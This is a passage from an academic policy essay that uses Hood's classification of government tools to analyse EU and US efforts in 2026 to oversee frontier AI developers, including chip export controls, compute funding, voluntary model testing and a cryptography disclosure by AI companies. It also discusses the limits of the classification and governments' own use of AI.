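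Doubts about legal standing and a lack of capacity could exhaust the European detector. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is roughly one person for each provider that received a request, which seems very few if the office wants to test models as well as read documents.

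The United States relies mainly on voluntary testing. Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The June order builds on this approach but has the National Security Agency decide which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Government staff do the testing, so the detector is organization, but they get access to the models by asking for it, which is nodality.

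Voluntary testing therefore depends on credibility, which developers and outsiders both have reason to doubt. Officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and safety, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about their independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, do independent assessments. A more basic weakness, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that developers can decline to take part.

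Voluntary testing can give officials a working model before its wider release, and a cooperative developer may explain things that officials would not think to ask about in a formal request. Compelled disclosure obtains information from companies that would rather not share it. The EU also has effectors it can use to act on what it learns. The German article Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The American order contains no comparable power, so officials who found a dangerous model would have to rely on another law to stop its release.

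### Finding effectors that lack a detector

The table compares the four levers, with information-gathering split into compelled and voluntary forms. The last column lists what the government still has to find out for each lever to work.

| Lever and case | Resource spent | Detects or effects | What would exhaust it | What the government must find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute funding: National AI Research Resource | Treasure | Effects | Money | Whether recipients use the compute as agreed |
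| Procurement: Defense Department and Anthropic | Treasure, then authority | Effects | Sellers' refusal; adverse court rulings | Which models contractors use |
| Licensing: US chip exports | Authority | Effects | Limits of the law; too few inspectors | Where chips go and who uses them |
| Compelled disclosure: EU AI Act | Authority, plus organization for testing | Detects | Limits of the law; too few staff | Whether answers are complete |
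| Voluntary testing: United States | Organization and nodality | Detects | Loss of trust; too few staff | What developers who decline are building |

Fourie's table would list a chip licence and an inspectorate as two options among many. Separating detectors from effectors shows that the licence depends on the inspectorate or another detector. The main practical benefit of the exercise is that it leads an analyst to ask, for every ban, permit or payment, how the government will know whether people have complied.

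At the December hearing, Scott wanted to cut off China's access to chips completely. Stricter licences would strengthen an existing effector but do little about chips that smugglers and intermediaries move undetected. To find those chips, Congress could pay for more inspectors, require foreign buyers to report where their machines are, or offer rewards for tips. To address remote access, Congress would first have to make sure the law covers it, then require data centre operators to report who is renting their chips.

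## What the classification leaves out

Hood's scheme can show that Congress's chip controls lack detectors, but not whether Congress will pay for any, who would gain if it did, or whether Nvidia could find the missing chips more easily than customs officers can. Political scientists raised similar problems about policy instruments long before any government had an AI strategy.

### Sorting tools without explaining them

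Hood asked whether collecting tools was any more useful than "collecting stamps". Page and McLean report that he expected his scheme to have little practical use. He thought it could help people put a complicated subject in some order and might prompt officials to reflect on their choices. Page and McLean find this modest view somewhat surprising. They attribute the scheme's lasting appeal to its clarity and to the attention it drew to how laws, payments and other instruments work across different policy areas. They also concede that the many examples in Hood's broad typologies could be considered anecdotal.

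Hood's classification does not explain why governments choose particular tools. In a chapter of *Designing Government*, Howlett (2005) describes an old split between economists, who deduced the right instrument from models of welfare, and political scientists, who preferred to build theories from governments' actual decisions. Hood's categories are compatible with either method.

In 2026 the European Union and the United States both wanted to know what frontier developers were building, and both had some of all four of Hood's resources. The EU compelled companies to answer, while the United States asked them to cooperate. Hood's terms describe this difference precisely but don't explain it. The explanation presumably involves where the companies are based, what the law already allowed and who was in office.

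The scheme does support a weaker prediction, that a lever will fail when the resource behind it runs out. Voluntary testing should break down when developers stop trusting the testers, and chip controls when there are too few inspectors. A researcher could test this by writing down now what each lever is likely to run short of and checking the list against what happens over a few years. Explaining a failure afterwards is much easier and proves less. Until someone runs that test, the scheme is best used as a checklist. Page and McLean quote the political scientist George Jones, who wrote that the checklist in an earlier book of Hood's could not predict the winner but would help administrators "make more intelligent bets".

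### Whose interests a tool serves

Lascoumes and Le Galès (2007), in *Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments*, object to the idea of a toolbox. They complain that much of the literature treats instruments as natural objects at a government's disposal, so that the only question is which one works best. In their view, an instrument organizes a relationship between the state and the people it addresses, favours some of those people over others, and has effects of its own, whatever the government's goal.

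They describe three such effects. The first is inertia, because people organize themselves around an instrument and then resist changing it. The second is that an instrument spreads a particular picture of the problem. When a government requires permits for an activity, for example, it marks that activity as dangerous. The third is that an instrument can promote a particular explanation of the problem. In their example, French crime statistics encouraged police, judges and politicians to link violence with young people and immigrant neighbourhoods, and this interpretation proved very hard to dislodge.

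Hood's scheme identifies the resources behind American testing of frontier models. Lascoumes and Le Galès would also ask what officials learn to regard as dangerous when the National Security Agency (NSA) selects models by their cyber capabilities. A model that is poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen might never qualify for testing. Once the agency and the companies have hired people to run cyber tests, a broader test will be harder to introduce.

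The classification does not show who gains from compute funding. A government can give a university credits to spend with a commercial cloud company, or a grant to run its own machines. Both are treasure effectors, but only the credits bring the cloud company a customer.

In his 2007 article, Hood replies by distinguishing three ways of studying instruments. Some scholars count types of institution, such as public corporations, as tools. Others study the politics of choosing tools. A third group, including Hood, looks for generic categories that do not depend on any institution or technology. He argues that the three approaches ask different questions, so one cannot refute another. He also argues that technological change makes technology-free analysis more necessary, because it gives researchers a fixed basis for comparison. A paper tax return from 1983 and a European demand for a model's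 documentation in 2026 are both requisitions, so an analyst can ask which gets more honest answers.

The disagreement is milder than it sounds, since Lascoumes and Le Galès say that they do not want to replace other approaches. The two articles appeared in the same issue of the journal *Governance*. Lascoumes and Le Galès base their own five-part typology partly on Hood's resources (although "nodality" and "treasure" appear as "modality" and "pressure" in the English text). For each type, they add the political relationship it sets up and the way the government justifies it.

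Hood's reply works if an analyst can identify the resource first and study the politics afterwards. Lascoumes and Le Galès doubt that the two can be separated so neatly, because they hold that an instrument's properties are inseparable from the aims people attribute to it. Linder and Peters (1989), in *Instruments of Government*, had already drawn attention to how people perceive instruments. Perception matters in the American case, where the White House presents early testing as voluntary and Conner calls it licensing in practice. Hood's categories can clarify that dispute, but they cannot explain why the White House prefers "voluntary" to "licensing".

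### Companies that hold the same resources

Hood and Margetts start from the resources a government has, but in AI, companies often have more of them. Companies know what their models can do before anyone else does, and they employ the people and own or rent the computers needed to find out more.

A joint statement that Anthropic (2026) issued with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 gives an example. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, to which both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027.

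In a joint statement with two other federal offices on 2 December, the NSA attributed the discoveries to American companies, although one would expect the government to be ahead in cryptography, since breaking codes is a large part of the NSA's work. The three offices judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and said they had consulted the same companies in reaching this assessment. The government therefore relied on the companies for the discoveries and, at least in part, for judging how serious they were.

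In Hood's terms, the government learned of the weaknesses through a passive nodal receiver, because the companies volunteered the information. This kind of detector takes the least effort to use, and here it worked, but it left the companies with a great deal of control over what the government heard and when. The companies also had a say in the public message. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a chaotic week in which seemingly mixed messages from officials and industry left even security experts unsure how bad things were. The coordinated statements of 5 December were an attempt to clear up the confusion.

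Companies also decide which discoveries to make public. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, which probably made them easier to publish.

One reply to this objection is that the four resources describe companies as well as governments. A large AI developer has nodality because many people use its products and read its announcements. Its treasure is its money and computing credits, and its organization is its researchers, data centres and models.

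Authority transfers less easily to companies. A company cannot fine a stranger or forbid a competitor to train a model. Contract and property law let it set terms of use, close accounts and choose who gets early access, but these rights bind only people who deal with the company, and they ultimately depend on the state's courts.

Some of what looks like company authority is better classified as organization. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A rule against such requests would be a prohibition, which users could break at the risk of losing their accounts. A model that refuses to help is more like a locked gate, though users may still look for a way around it.

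Treating companies this way also makes it easier to analyse the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Six American companies signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December to each form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of that month, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

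The companies are spending their own treasure on a detector at the government's request. How much the government learns will depend on what they or their auditors pass on. When Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, responded to the cryptography findings, he reminded the companies that they had committed in the accord to act responsibly. A reminder is a message, so it uses nodality. To use authority, he would need a law that lets him give them orders.

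The reply largely succeeds if the analyst redefines authority for private bodies. The analyst must then draw up two inventories, one for the government and one for the company. Hood's scheme explains little about how the two sides bargain once each has something the other needs.

### What a lever acts on, how hard, and with which others

Hood's "authority effector" category covers a licence to export chips, a binding Czech plan to open public data, an order to suspend access to a model and a ban on using Claude in defence work. These act on hardware, data, a model and a use respectively, but the category doesn't distinguish between them. The differences matter in practice because inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but a model is a file that someone can copy.

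Specialists in compute governance, which means influencing AI through the hardware it runs on, start from the target instead. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), an influential example, argues that compute is a good place to intervene because it is detectable, excludable (a supplier can keep it from someone), quantifiable, and produced by a few companies. The paper divides what governments can do with compute into three parts. Visibility means knowing who has how much compute and what they use it for. Allocation means steering it towards some projects or developers and away from others. Enforcement means using control over compute to stop people who break the rules.

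A much older rival classification divides policy tools into carrots, sticks and sermons. *Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons* (1998), edited by Marie-Louise Bemelmans-Videc, Ray Rist and Evert Vedung, uses these names for economic means, regulation and information. Olejniczak and colleagues (2025), who studied the book's influence, describe the typology as straightforward and easy to remember. Hood's term "nodality" is probably harder to understand and remember. The table applies the three classifications to the same levers. The placements follow from the definitions, not from a published comparison.

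| Lever | Hood's scheme | Carrots, sticks and sermons | Compute governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for university compute | Treasure effector | Carrot | Allocation |
| State-run supercomputer | Organization effector | No clear place | Allocation |
| Export licence for chips | Authority effector | Stick | Allocation or enforcement |
| Duty on data centres to report who rents chips | Authority detector | Stick | Visibility |
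| Public warning about misuse of AI | Nodality effector | Sermon | No clear place |

Hood's scheme does well at separating export licences from reporting duties, which the division into carrots, sticks and sermons cannot do. That division also has no obvious category for work the government does itself. The compute-governance division separates gathering information from acting, much as Hood's scheme does, and its terms are easier to use when discussing chips. But it groups grants with state-run computers, even though grants depend on money and the computers depend on engineers and electricity. It also does not cover policy tools that don't involve hardware.

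None of the three records how strict a measure is. Hood and Margetts discuss how far each resource constrains people, but a mild permit and a severe one still fall into the same category. Fourie's levels of intervention are one way to record strictness, and an analyst could just as easily add a column for the target, so the omission is an inconvenience rather than a serious flaw.

The classification can list the tools a policy combines, but it does not show whether they help or hinder one another. It does allow for mixtures; according to IPPA's guide, any policy solution will combine the four tools. Azin and Zandhessami cite research on "policy mixes", which studies how instruments work together and finds that governments usually need complicated combinations for new technologies.

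In the cryptography case, the government learned of the weaknesses because two companies chose to report them. If it had responded by banning the models that found them, other developers might not have reported weaknesses they found later, and a use of authority would have damaged a nodal detector. That risk is real but easy to exaggerate, since Anthropic cooperated despite its court fight with the Defense Department.

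### Government as a target and as a user of AI

Because Hood's scheme deals with the point where government meets society, it does not easily fit measures that governments aim at themselves. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners, operators and vendors of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that its guidance told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. The scheme covers vendors, which are outside government, but it covers a military office that runs its own network only if the analyst treats the NSA as the government and the office as part of society. This reading is workable but slightly strained, and much of what national AI strategies propose for public administration requires it too.

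Governments also use AI, which changes the tools themselves. Dunleavy and Margetts (2023) argue in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance* that AI greatly increases public agencies' capacity to classify, detect, measure, predict, personalize and simulate. Agencies already use machine learning to detect tax fraud and online harms, and could use it to spot companies that are heading for bankruptcy.

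Dunleavy and Margetts think the deeper change is in what officials keep. Traditional bureaucracies reduced each encounter with the public to a few fixed entries on a form and threw the rest away. An agency can now store a whole interview or the video from a police officer's camera, and search it years later for details nobody thought to ask about at the time. Citizens can record officials too. Dunleavy and Margetts cite Darnella Frazier, the teenager whose video undermined the Minneapolis police's first account of George Floyd's death.

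Hood's defenders can answer that these are familiar detectors working better, which agrees with his and Margetts's 2007 conclusion that digital technology had changed detectors more than effectors. In *Transforming Government* by Andrews, Koch and colleagues (2025), Lodge recalls that Hood named automation as one of the major trends in government about three decades ago, and suggested that New Public Management partly reflected it, as offices got rid of typing pools and paper files. Lodge adds that language models may have changed the nature of automation.

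Prediction does not fit Hood's classification so well. A model that ranks taxpayers by their likelihood of fraud neither collects new information about them nor acts on them. It works between the detector and the effector, where officials decide whom to act on. Hood left out that part of the control system, which was reasonable when officials made these decisions in their heads. If software does more of this work, the classification will miss some of AI's most important effects on government.

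AI may also increase capacity, which is the limit on organization. The EU's 36 model evaluators could check many more documents if reliable software read them first. But Dunleavy and Margetts stress that governments have lagged well behind technology companies, and they cite Britain's National Audit Office, which found in 2023 that outdated systems and ageing data were a major constraint on improving services. An agency with such systems will probably rent a model from a private developer. By the snowplough test, it is then using treasure as well as organization, and it could lose part of its capacity if the developer withdrew the model or changed the terms. If the agency regulates AI, that developer might well be one of the companies it supervises.
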